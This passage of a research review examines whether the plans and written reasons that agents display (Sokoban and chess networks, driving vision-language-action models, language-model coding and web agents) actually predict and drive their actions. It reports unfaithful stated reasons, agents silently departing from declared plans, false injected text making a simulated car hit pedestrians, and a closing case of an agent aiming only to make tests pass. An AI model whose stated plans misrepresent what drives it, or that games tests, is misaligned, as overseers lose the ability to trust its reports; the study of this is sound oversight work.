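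| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Effect of edits, average | Effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

For the best-case figure, the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping a box. For boxes, this figure was much higher than the average, which suggests that the agent often resisted edits that would have ruined the level.

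In the second row, a probe predicted the agent's own steps fairly well, but editing the activations it read almost never changed those steps, so prediction and influence need separate tests. Bush and colleagues had steered the agent's steps with up to 98.8 per cent success, but they gave it two routes that both solved the level and kept the edit in place along the whole short route. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so the rest of the activations still described the old path. Their edits may also have had little effect because the network mainly plans where the boxes go and works out its own steps from that.

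When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed that. So the plan influences behaviour, but the agent isn't committed to it in Bratman's sense, because it drops the plan once it finds a better one. The researchers warn that leftover traces of the old plan could also explain this. They could, however, lock the agent into a plan when two options were equally good.

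The two groups disagree somewhat about how the agent arrives at its plan. Bush and colleagues take the replaced routes as signs that the agent evaluates alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a record of how good each competing plan was and didn't find one, so they claim strong evidence for a plan but only limited evidence for a search among plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Particular parts of the memory represent pushes in particular directions, and the learned connections between them extend a path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, while negative values mark obstacles. This agrees with what Bush and colleagues saw in the arrows.

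The agent also sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, which would mislead anyone who saw only its moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its decoded plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times, so the agent appears to be gaining time to plan before it makes a push that it can't undo.

### Looking ahead in chess

Sokoban has no opponent, and a network that plays it can predict the result of every push, but a chess plan longer than one move has to include a guess about what the other player will do. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The network takes in a position and recommends a move.

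The chess network studied by Jenner and colleagues has activations arranged by square, like those of the Sokoban agent. They used activation patching, which replaces some activations with ones from a different input and measures how much the output changes. Patching the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the recommended move. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of future moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

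The researchers chose tactical puzzles where looking ahead is especially useful, and the probe's 92 per cent accuracy applies only to positions where Leela finds a single best line. The probe predicted the best move, which was not necessarily the one Leela would go on to play. The result shows that a network can learn to look ahead without anyone building a search into it, but not how often this happens.

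In a follow-up study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this depended heavily on the position. He also found evidence that it considers several lines of play at once, so a display of only one line could leave out others. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network, so even a correct line inside the network might not determine the move.

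### Whether written reasons steer a car

Some recent driving systems are vision-language-action models. Before acting, they write a few sentences about the scene ("slow down for the pedestrian") and then output a trajectory, a series of positions for the next few seconds. The trajectory is a plan in the sense used so far, and the sentences give a reason for it. Because the reason is ordinary text, researchers can rewrite it and see whether the trajectory changes, without training a probe.

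Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, first tested whether a driving model needed its written reasons. They trained versions of the model with different information missing. Over three seconds of simulated driving, the full model scored 92.4. A version that wrote no reasons scored 92.6, and one with neither reasons nor cameras scored 92.5. But when they removed the text describing the car's speed, past positions and route, the score fell to 79.2, even though that version had cameras and wrote reasons. The models had mostly learned to continue the car's recent movement.

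They then replaced the decision in the full model's written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The score hardly changed, at 92.2. A car that followed the wrong decision should have driven noticeably worse, although two different trajectories can earn the same score. In another test, they mirrored the sideways movement in the description of the car's past. The model reversed its planned manoeuvre, but in every sample they inspected it still wrote reasons for going the original way.

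Agreement between a model's stated reasons and its driving does not prove that the reasons influence the driving either. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared ORION with two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model. ORION's statements about speeding up or slowing down agreed best with what it did. When the researchers fed it a text it had once written before braking, it shortened its planned path in 81.9 per cent of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. But the same words in random order had almost the same effect, and a text that only repeated the word "depicts" had nearly twice as much. The text and the trajectory most likely agree because both normally follow from the same camera images.

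Alpamayo 1.5, the newer version, did respond to the meaning of the text. A false report of a car ahead shortened its planned path, and a command to accelerate lengthened it slightly. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the false report, it was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The researchers also put real obstacles on the road and kept telling the model that the way was clear. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four, though it always stopped for both without the false text. It still stopped for a parked car that blocked the lane. A written reason that influences the driving therefore makes the system easier to understand, but it also lets a mistake in the text cause a crash.

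Nguyen and colleagues warn that their effects are probably upper bounds, because they tested Alpamayo in a simulator, where its vision may have been less reliable than on the real streets it had trained on. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. Contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory unchanged, although they tried this on only one scene.

The most careful comparison so far covers four models, on hundreds of recorded real scenes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured how far an edit to the reasons moved the trajectory, then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning. This removes the effect of mere rewording. To give the result a scale, they also blanked out the cameras. The table shows the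 average shift for each edit as a percentage of the shift from blanking the cameras, calculated from their figures:

| Model | Reasons deleted | Replaced with filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| ORION | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

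AutoVLA and ORION depend more on the presence of text than on its content. For ORION, the result of shuffling the words is consistent with this. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) draws a useful distinction for such cases between functional reasoning, which improves performance, and faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decides, and reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

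Alpamayo 1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Changing what its reasons say moves the trajectory, but deleting them has no more effect than paraphrasing them, so the model doesn't need the text to find its usual path. The text's influence is real, but at most about a fifth of that of the cameras. This is the best available estimate because it draws on many more scenes than Chembu and colleagues used and more familiar images than Nguyen and colleagues used.

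Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons describe the trajectory that follows. When AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5 this happened in 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The measure may be unfair to Alpamayo because some of its statements concern small movements within a lane, such as nudging left around a truck, and on a road that bends right the car would still end up on the right. Still, the text's accuracy and its influence have to be measured separately. AutoVLA's text predicts direction well but its content has little influence on the trajectory, and the opposite holds for Alpamayo 1.5.

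Written reasons can still drive behaviour in some cases. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a simulated robot arm received a corrupted instruction. When researchers replaced its reasoning with the text it would have written under the correct instruction, its success rate recovered by 47.8 percentage points. Bad reasoning did the most damage on tasks where only language determined the goal. A car's recent movement and surroundings usually leave few sensible paths, so less depends on the text.

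Training may also matter. Alpamayo 1.5 had extra reinforcement learning to make its actions match its text, and Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in the older version. When Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward accurate paths and a correct format, the link between reasons and driving didn't improve.

### Plans inside and plans on display

The Sokoban agent outputs a single move, but it holds a plan that reaches about 50 steps ahead. An agent's output can therefore be a small part of what it has planned, and this could be true even of an agent that outputs plans. The Generative Planning Method's driving agent displays one second of setpoints, but its network might already represent a turn that it will make in three seconds, in which case the displayed plan would be correct but incomplete.

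For the steps that the agent carries out, a displayed plan passes the intervention test almost by definition, but only because the plan is a list of commands. If someone changes the third setpoint in the stored plan and the agent keeps that plan, it will send the changed setpoint to the controller two steps later. No one can claim as much for most of the written reasons above. The plan doesn't pass the test for steps that the agent discards, since editing those normally changes nothing. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) notes that robots that output chunks of actions usually discard part of each chunk.

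The Generative Planning Method is a partial exception, because it scores the rest of the old plan before deciding whether to keep it. If someone moved the last setpoint towards a wall, the old plan's estimated value would probably fall, and the agent might switch to a new plan at once. The last setpoint would then have affected the car's behaviour even though the car never drove towards it, so it would be wrong to read it as a forecast.

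### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares the plan a policy displays with the plan inside it, although the tools to do so exist. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) trains linear probes on a robot model that outputs chunks of actions, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets out how to probe and steer such models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of a real robot arm by editing activations. But *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls this area "significantly underexplored", and these projects look for features such as speed, height or progress on a task rather than plans.

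The Generative Planning Method's driving agent computes all twenty setpoints from a compressed observation. Researchers could start by training probes on this observation to predict where the car will be after one, two and five seconds. The agent receives its route as an input, so a probe might detect the next turn from the route even if the agent had planned nothing. The researchers would therefore need baseline probes trained only on the inputs, as in the Sokoban study. They would then find the moments when the prediction from the compressed observation differs from the displayed plan for the next second, and check which one the car follows.

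The last step would be to edit the activations towards, say, a left turn. The agent builds its compressed observation afresh at every step, so the researchers would have to repeat the edit each time, as Bush and colleagues did. If the displayed plan and the car both turned left, the display would show something the network uses. If the displayed plan turned left but the car soon replaced it and drove straight on, the display would show only a proposal. The edit might also leave the displayed second unchanged and make the car turn left after it, so a passenger watching the screen would have had no warning.

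## Whether language-model agents carry out the plans they state

In a language-model agent, software sends text to a language model, carries out the action named in the reply, such as opening a file or clicking a link, and sends back the result. In a common design called ReAct, the model writes a short thought and an action at each step. If it also wrote a plan at the start, the plan stays in the text the model receives every time, but nothing forces the next action to match it.

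Unlike a row of setpoints, a plan in words can include alternatives. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to heat a tomato and throw it away. Its plan allowed for the tomato being in the fridge or on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop and put it in the microwave. But after twenty actions it was still operating the microwave and hadn't taken the tomato to the bin. The plan didn't match how the run ended, although the agent may never have abandoned it.

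Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning, but its role varies. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason that way. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) mostly studied ordinary Llama models, plus one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They say that testing a reasoning model tuned by reinforcement learning would be one of the most informative next steps. Neither they nor Oota and colleagues isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on whether an agent keeps its plans.

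### Keeping the declared order

Oota and colleagues let a model choose between four kinds of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, and a sequential plan is a list that the agent may revise as it goes. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals with steps under each. A search plan is a set of several competing plans from which the agent picks one.

They then compared three conditions. In the first, the agent used ReAct without a plan. In the second, the model chose a kind of plan and wrote one, and the agent ran the same ReAct loop with the plan in its text. In the third, a program passed the task to software built for the chosen kind of plan, which enforced the plan's structure. The same model wrote and carried out the plans, so they were the agent's own, although it wrote them because the researchers asked.

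The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text, Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified requires the agent to fix reported bugs in real software.

To check the unenforced plans, a rule-based program removed any text that named no action and tried to match each remaining step to something the agent did. A run kept its plan only if every step had a match and the matches came in the planned order. Extra actions in between did not count against it. An agent that planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine could look at a second countertop on the way and still pass. These are the percentages of runs that kept the plan:

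| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
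| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

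The agents kept 12 to 25 per cent of their plans on SWE-bench and 42 to 68 per cent on WebArena. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the three benchmarks other than WebArena, but the SWE-bench figures go as low as 12. This discrepancy doesn't change the main finding that, in ten of the twelve rows, the agent departed from its plan in more than half of the runs.

### What counts as departing

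The percentages fall steeply as plans get longer, partly because a plan counts as carried out only if the agent follows every step. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of following each step would follow 51 per cent of three-step plans in full, but only 21 per cent of seven-step plans.

DeepSeek-V4's results on Mind2Web roughly fit a constant probability of carrying out each step. The agent carried out 39 per cent of its plans of four or five steps, which implies a probability of about 0.81 per step. That predicts 26 per cent for six or seven steps and 15 per cent for eight to ten, and the actual figures were 31 and 10 per cent. For Gemma 4 on ALFWorld, the same calculation predicts 36 per cent for plans of six or seven steps, but the agent carried out only 5 per cent. Longer plans may go with harder tasks, and each run was limited to 24 actions, so an agent could also run out of actions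 before finishing a long plan.

The check also treats all kinds of plan alike, although they commit the agent to different things. The researchers' instructions define a sequential plan as one whose later steps may change in number or order after new observations. An agent that declares such a plan and then changes those steps fails the check, even though it said it might change them. Most of DeepSeek-V4's plans on ALFWorld were sequential. The problem is worse for search plans, because an agent that succeeds with one alternative has no reason to carry out the others.

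Predefined plans are the fairest test, since the agent has marked them as fixed. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 kept to 28 to 30 per cent of their predefined plans and 21 to 23 per cent of their sequential ones. On Mind2Web, they kept to 26 to 29 per cent of the predefined plans and 51 to 57 per cent of the sequential ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the models may have used the two kinds of plan for different tasks. But the results don't show that agents are consistently more likely to keep to predefined plans.

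Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 per cent of them. Chance alone would have produced about 55 per cent agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.35, on a scale where 0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa with each person was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. So the program is not much worse than a human judge, but human judges often disagree about whether an agent has followed its plan. The table's figures are therefore rough, and a difference of a few points between two models means little.

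### Making the agent follow the plan

On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 0.48 with a plan in its text to 0.92 with an enforced structure. This is the study's most striking result, but most of the gain did not come from holding the agent to a single plan. The next table gives success rates on ALFWorld in per cent:

| Model | No plan | Plan not enforced | Predefined plan enforced | Model's own choice enforced | Best kind enforced |
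|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.7 | 79.6 (search) |
| Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 56.0 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |

The 91.8 per cent comes from search, in which the agent wrote about three plans per task and tried each from a fresh start, and a language model acting as judge picked the most promising run. Extra attempts explain some of the advantage, since the agent without a plan rose from 44.0 to 52.6 per cent success when it also had three attempts and the same judge. The rest must come from how search generates and carries out its plans. Someone who read the plans beforehand would not know which one the judge would choose.

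The fourth column, where a fixed plan is enforced, comes closest to making an agent carry out the plan it stated. Enforcement helped Gemma 4 enormously, DeepSeek-V4 somewhat and Qwen3.6 hardly at all. On WebArena, however, it lowered DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 47 to 37 per cent. Websites often show an agent something it couldn't have known in advance, and the theory of replanning predicts that a fixed plan will hurt performance in such cases.

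Even an enforced plan shows only the order of the steps, because the agent may not complete them all. With predefined plans on SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 completed an average of 1.4 out of 4.8 steps and finished the whole plan in 1 per cent of tasks. It still fixed about 37 per cent of the bugs, so it made most of its fixes without completing the plan.

How sensible a plan looks isn't a much better guide to whether the agent will succeed. Oota and colleagues had a language model score the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. Within each kind of plan, the correlation between this score and success was at most 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's unenforced plans averaged 2.84, as high as any, but the model succeeded less often with them than in any of its other planning conditions.

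### Following somebody else's plan

Many coding agents get their plan from their developers, who put it in the instructions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on a software project. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The researchers also tried plans with phases removed, added or reordered, and a version with no plan.

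An agent that departs from the plan here has failed to follow an instruction, rather than misdescribed what it was going to do. But because the researchers controlled the plan, they could change it and see whether the agent's behaviour changed too, which Oota and colleagues' design doesn't allow.

Their measure of compliance combines three scores:

$$PC = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

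Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once. To score order, the program finds the largest set of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order and divides its size by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work that aren't in the plan.

Suppose an agent finds the code, patches it and stops. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance is 0.63. An agent that writes its test first and then does the rest in order scores 1 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity, so its compliance is 0.91. Both runs would fail Oota and colleagues' check, so a compliance of 0.9 in one study and a rate of 25 per cent in the other could describe fairly similar behaviour.

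The researchers also used rules to judge actions here. The rules count inspecting files as finding code, and editing the application as patching. When two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's, with a kappa of 0.99. Agreement was much higher than in Oota and colleagues' study because the question is easier, since people can readily tell whether an agent is editing a file. The labels don't show whether the agent edited the right file, or whether the edit had anything to do with the test before it.

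Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, followed the plan's phases in order but added others, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan, but it left phases out or did them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan least.

Some of DeepSeek-R1's low compliance scores have little to do with whether it followed the plan. When the researchers removed the reproduction phase from the instructions, the model wrote malformed commands in 349 runs, which caused repeated errors and ended those runs early. A run that ends early gets a low score even if the agent was following the plan until then.

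### A language model as judge

Rules work for coding because the actions fall into a few recognisable types. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), Jia, Huang and colleagues instead used a language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to compare an agent's actions with its plan on open-web research tasks. Their GPA (goal, plan, action) framework scores plan quality and plan adherence separately, because an agent can faithfully follow a bad plan or succeed after abandoning a good one.

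The agent's managing component wrote the plans as it worked and delegated searches to another component. If the agent stated a new plan, the judge used that plan from then on and did not penalize the change.

Human annotators had found 281 errors of all kinds in 59 test runs. Jia and colleagues' own annotators traced 65 of these at least partly to a failure to follow the plan, and only 14 to the quality of the plan. The original annotators had rated 52 of the 65 as high-impact. In this sample, a reader who checked only whether the plan made sense would have missed most of the high-impact errors.

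The judge's scores for plan adherence, on a three-level scale, matched a person's in 86 per cent of runs. It was less reliable about individual errors. It found 58 of the 65 adherence errors (a recall of 0.89), but its precision was only 0.52. Jia and colleagues attribute the low precision partly to the small number of such errors and partly to gaps in the original annotations. The published rates also fit a simpler explanation, that the judge flagged 53 other errors from the list of 281 that people had classified under different headings. It seems to have trouble telling departures from the plan apart from other mistakes.

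Jia and colleagues didn't score plan adherence for two other agents, one for coding and one for data analysis, because neither wrote out a plan to examine. High adherence across a group of agents could therefore be partly due to leaving out agents that don't write out their plans.

| Study | Whose plan | Who judged adherence | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | The agent's own, from its normal work | Claude 4 Sonnet | 86 per cent on a three-level scale |
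| Liu and colleagues | The developers' or researchers' | Rules | Kappa of 0.99, for types of action |
| Mehta and Datta | The agent's own, on request | Claude Opus 4.6 | None reported |
| Oota and colleagues | The agent's own, on request | Rules | Kappa of 0.31 and 0.34 |

### Sensible revision

These scores don't record why an agent left its plan. The reason matters for the commitment reading, because an agent that changes course in response to something it has learned hasn't broken a commitment in Bratman's sense.

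On easy bugs, where the bug report probably already included the fault's location, GPT-5 mini tended to go straight from finding the code to patching it. On harder bugs, it wrote the reproduction test more often. Its failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely when they succeeded. This is weak evidence that following the plan caused the success, because an agent in difficulty may also fail to reach the last phase.

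Following the plan kept the agents from solving a few bugs that they solved without it. Liu and colleagues found that in these cases the agent, when given the standard plan, wrote an incorrect reproduction test and then repeatedly tried to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

An agent could help readers of its plan by announcing any changes to it. Jia and colleagues' judge can follow an announced revision, but if an agent skips a step without saying so, an observer can't tell whether it decided the step was unnecessary or lost track of it.

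### Plans that fade

A language-model agent may lose track of its plan. As a run goes on, error messages, file contents and the agent's own reasoning accumulate, and the plan becomes a small part of a long text. Models are known to make poorer use of material from earlier in such a text.

Mehta and Datta looked for this inside the network. They had an agent on ALFWorld write a step-by-step plan early in each task, and saved everything it did. Before each action that followed the plan, they gave the model two versions of the history. Version A contained the request for a plan and the agent's answer, while version B left both out and was otherwise identical. They then compared the network's activations, $h_A$ and $h_B$, at the end of the two texts:

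$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_A, h_B)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a contrast of zero means that removing the plan did not change the direction. For Llama-3.1-70B, the contrast averaged over 80 tasks was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. For a smaller Llama model, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

Mehta and Datta say their result doesn't show that the model forgets its plan almost at once. In version B the model never saw the plan, so it had nothing to forget. A proper test would give the model the plan in both versions and later delete it from one.

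The two versions also differ in more than the plan's content. One is longer, which shifts the position of everything after the plan, and contains an extra question and answer. Mehta and Datta list controls that could separate these effects but that their study lacks: filler text of the same length, plans with shuffled steps, paraphrases, and plans with parts removed.

Another problem is that version B includes the thoughts that the agent wrote while it could see the plan. If one of them mentions going to the sink next, version B still contains part of the plan. The situation can also make the next step obvious. An agent holding a dirty mug that has to put a clean one in the coffee machine will probably go to the sink whether or not it can see a plan. The plan could therefore make little difference to the network's activations even when the agent follows it perfectly.

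The fall isn't universal either. In an exploratory test with Qwen3-32B on 15 tasks, the contrast grew over the run, to about 0.13.

Mehta and Datta also examined 31 runs that Claude Opus 4.6 had classified as departing from the agent's plan. In about three-quarters of them, the contrast fell below 0.05 before the first departure. Across all 31 runs, the fall came an average of 4.45 steps before the departure. This is consistent with agents straying once the plan has lost its influence. But the contrast falls quickly in the Llama runs in general, so the fall would often come before a departure even if the two were unrelated. Testing whether they are related would require a comparison with runs in which the agent kept to its plan.

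Reminders test for forgetting more directly, since an agent that has lost track of its plan should do better when it sees the plan again. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps, and all four models fixed more bugs. But compliance rose clearly only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three. Reminders must have helped those three in some way other than restoring forgotten phases, perhaps by bringing the agent back from a side issue.

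On ALFWorld, Mehta and Datta found no benefit from putting the plan back into the text. The number of tasks solved, out of 30, differed by at most one whether they did this always, never, or only when a probe suggested it. These tasks are shorter than fixing a bug in a large project, so the agent may have had less to forget.

Another experiment used agents whose software deleted older messages to save space. With the full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7 per cent of 150 runs. When it kept only its instructions and the last four messages, it succeeded in 22.0 per cent, and when it also kept the plan, it succeeded in 20.7 per cent. The agent evidently needed its record of what it had seen and done far more than its plan.

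### Plans that never governed the action

An agent's actions can also match a plan without being guided by it. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the instructions, in most runs Devstral-small still found the code, wrote a reproduction test, patched the code and validated the patch. The model had presumably learned this routine in training, so its high compliance under the standard plan is poor evidence that the plan guided it.

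When the researchers told the agent to patch the code before writing the reproduction test, Devstral-small kept to its usual order. On the bugs it fixed, its order score was 0.75, which is the score the old order gets under the new plan. When they left reproduction out of the plan, it often wrote the test anyway. Omitting that step did have some effect, since both Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently under this plan than with no plan.

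A plan can also influence an agent that doesn't follow it closely. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than any other model, yet its success rate dropped substantially when the plan was removed. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a plan can still guide the model's reasoning from step to step. How closely an agent follows a plan is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the plan influences it, and the same was true of the written reasons of some driving models.

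The plans in this study came from outside the agent, and an agent's own plan might guide it more than these did. The obvious test is to rewrite a plan the agent has just produced, for instance by replacing the countertop with the fridge, and see where the agent goes. None of the four studies did this. Mehta and Datta came close: their model produced an action for every history with the plan removed, but they discarded these actions and analysed only the activations. Comparing them with the actions produced when the plan was present would have shown how often removing a plan changes the agent's next action.

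When a program gives an agent the steps of its plan one at a time, the agent follows their order because the software enforces it. This makes the plan a better forecast of what the agent will do, much as open-loop execution does for a robot. But the engineers have committed the agent to the plan, so the question of whether the model is committed to it hardly arises.

### Sincerity and goals

A person's statement of a plan is sincere if they intend, at the time, to do what they say. Later behaviour is imperfect evidence of sincerity. Someone can sincerely promise to come to dinner and then fall ill, or promise without intending to come and then come anyway. Likewise, a broken plan doesn't prove that an agent was insincere when it wrote the plan, so the agent with the tomato may have meant to reach the bin.

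Even when an agent follows its stated plan, the plan may not describe what produced its behaviour. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that some models had already seen the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, or successful solutions to them, during training. Such a model could find the code, write a test, patch and validate in the planned order while recalling the patch from training. It would comply fully with the plan, but a reader would be misled about how it solved the problem. Average compliance was 13 per cent lower on a benchmark designed to reduce this risk. But those bugs were also harder, and the comparison uses only 31 of them, so it can't show how much of the compliance came from memory.

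Written reasoning raises the same difficulty at every step. Mehta and Datta observed that a reasoning model restates parts of its plan as it works through later actions. These restatements let a reader see that the plan is still in the text, and they may help the agent by moving the plan closer to the point where it chooses its next action. But a model that has learned to write this way might restate its plan whether or not doing so affects its choice. To test whether it does, researchers would have to edit both the restatement and the original plan, since changing only one would leave the other in the text.

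Even a sincere plan that the agent follows to the end may not reveal its goal. Suppose two coding agents both plan to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, patch it and run the tests. One is trying to fix the bug and the other to make the tests pass. As long as the tests cover the bug completely, the agents can write the same plan and carry out the same actions, and both will score perfectly on any measure of adherence. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level can behave identically when the coin is always at the end.

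An incomplete test suite would distinguish an agent that wants the bug fixed from one that only wants the tests to pass. The first should keep working after the tests pass if it can see that the fault remains, while the second has no reason to continue. Their written plans might also differ, since these agents can state their goals in words, which a driving agent can't do with setpoints. But the user also asked for the bug to be fixed, and a model can repeat that request at the top of its plan regardless of what its later choices depend on.
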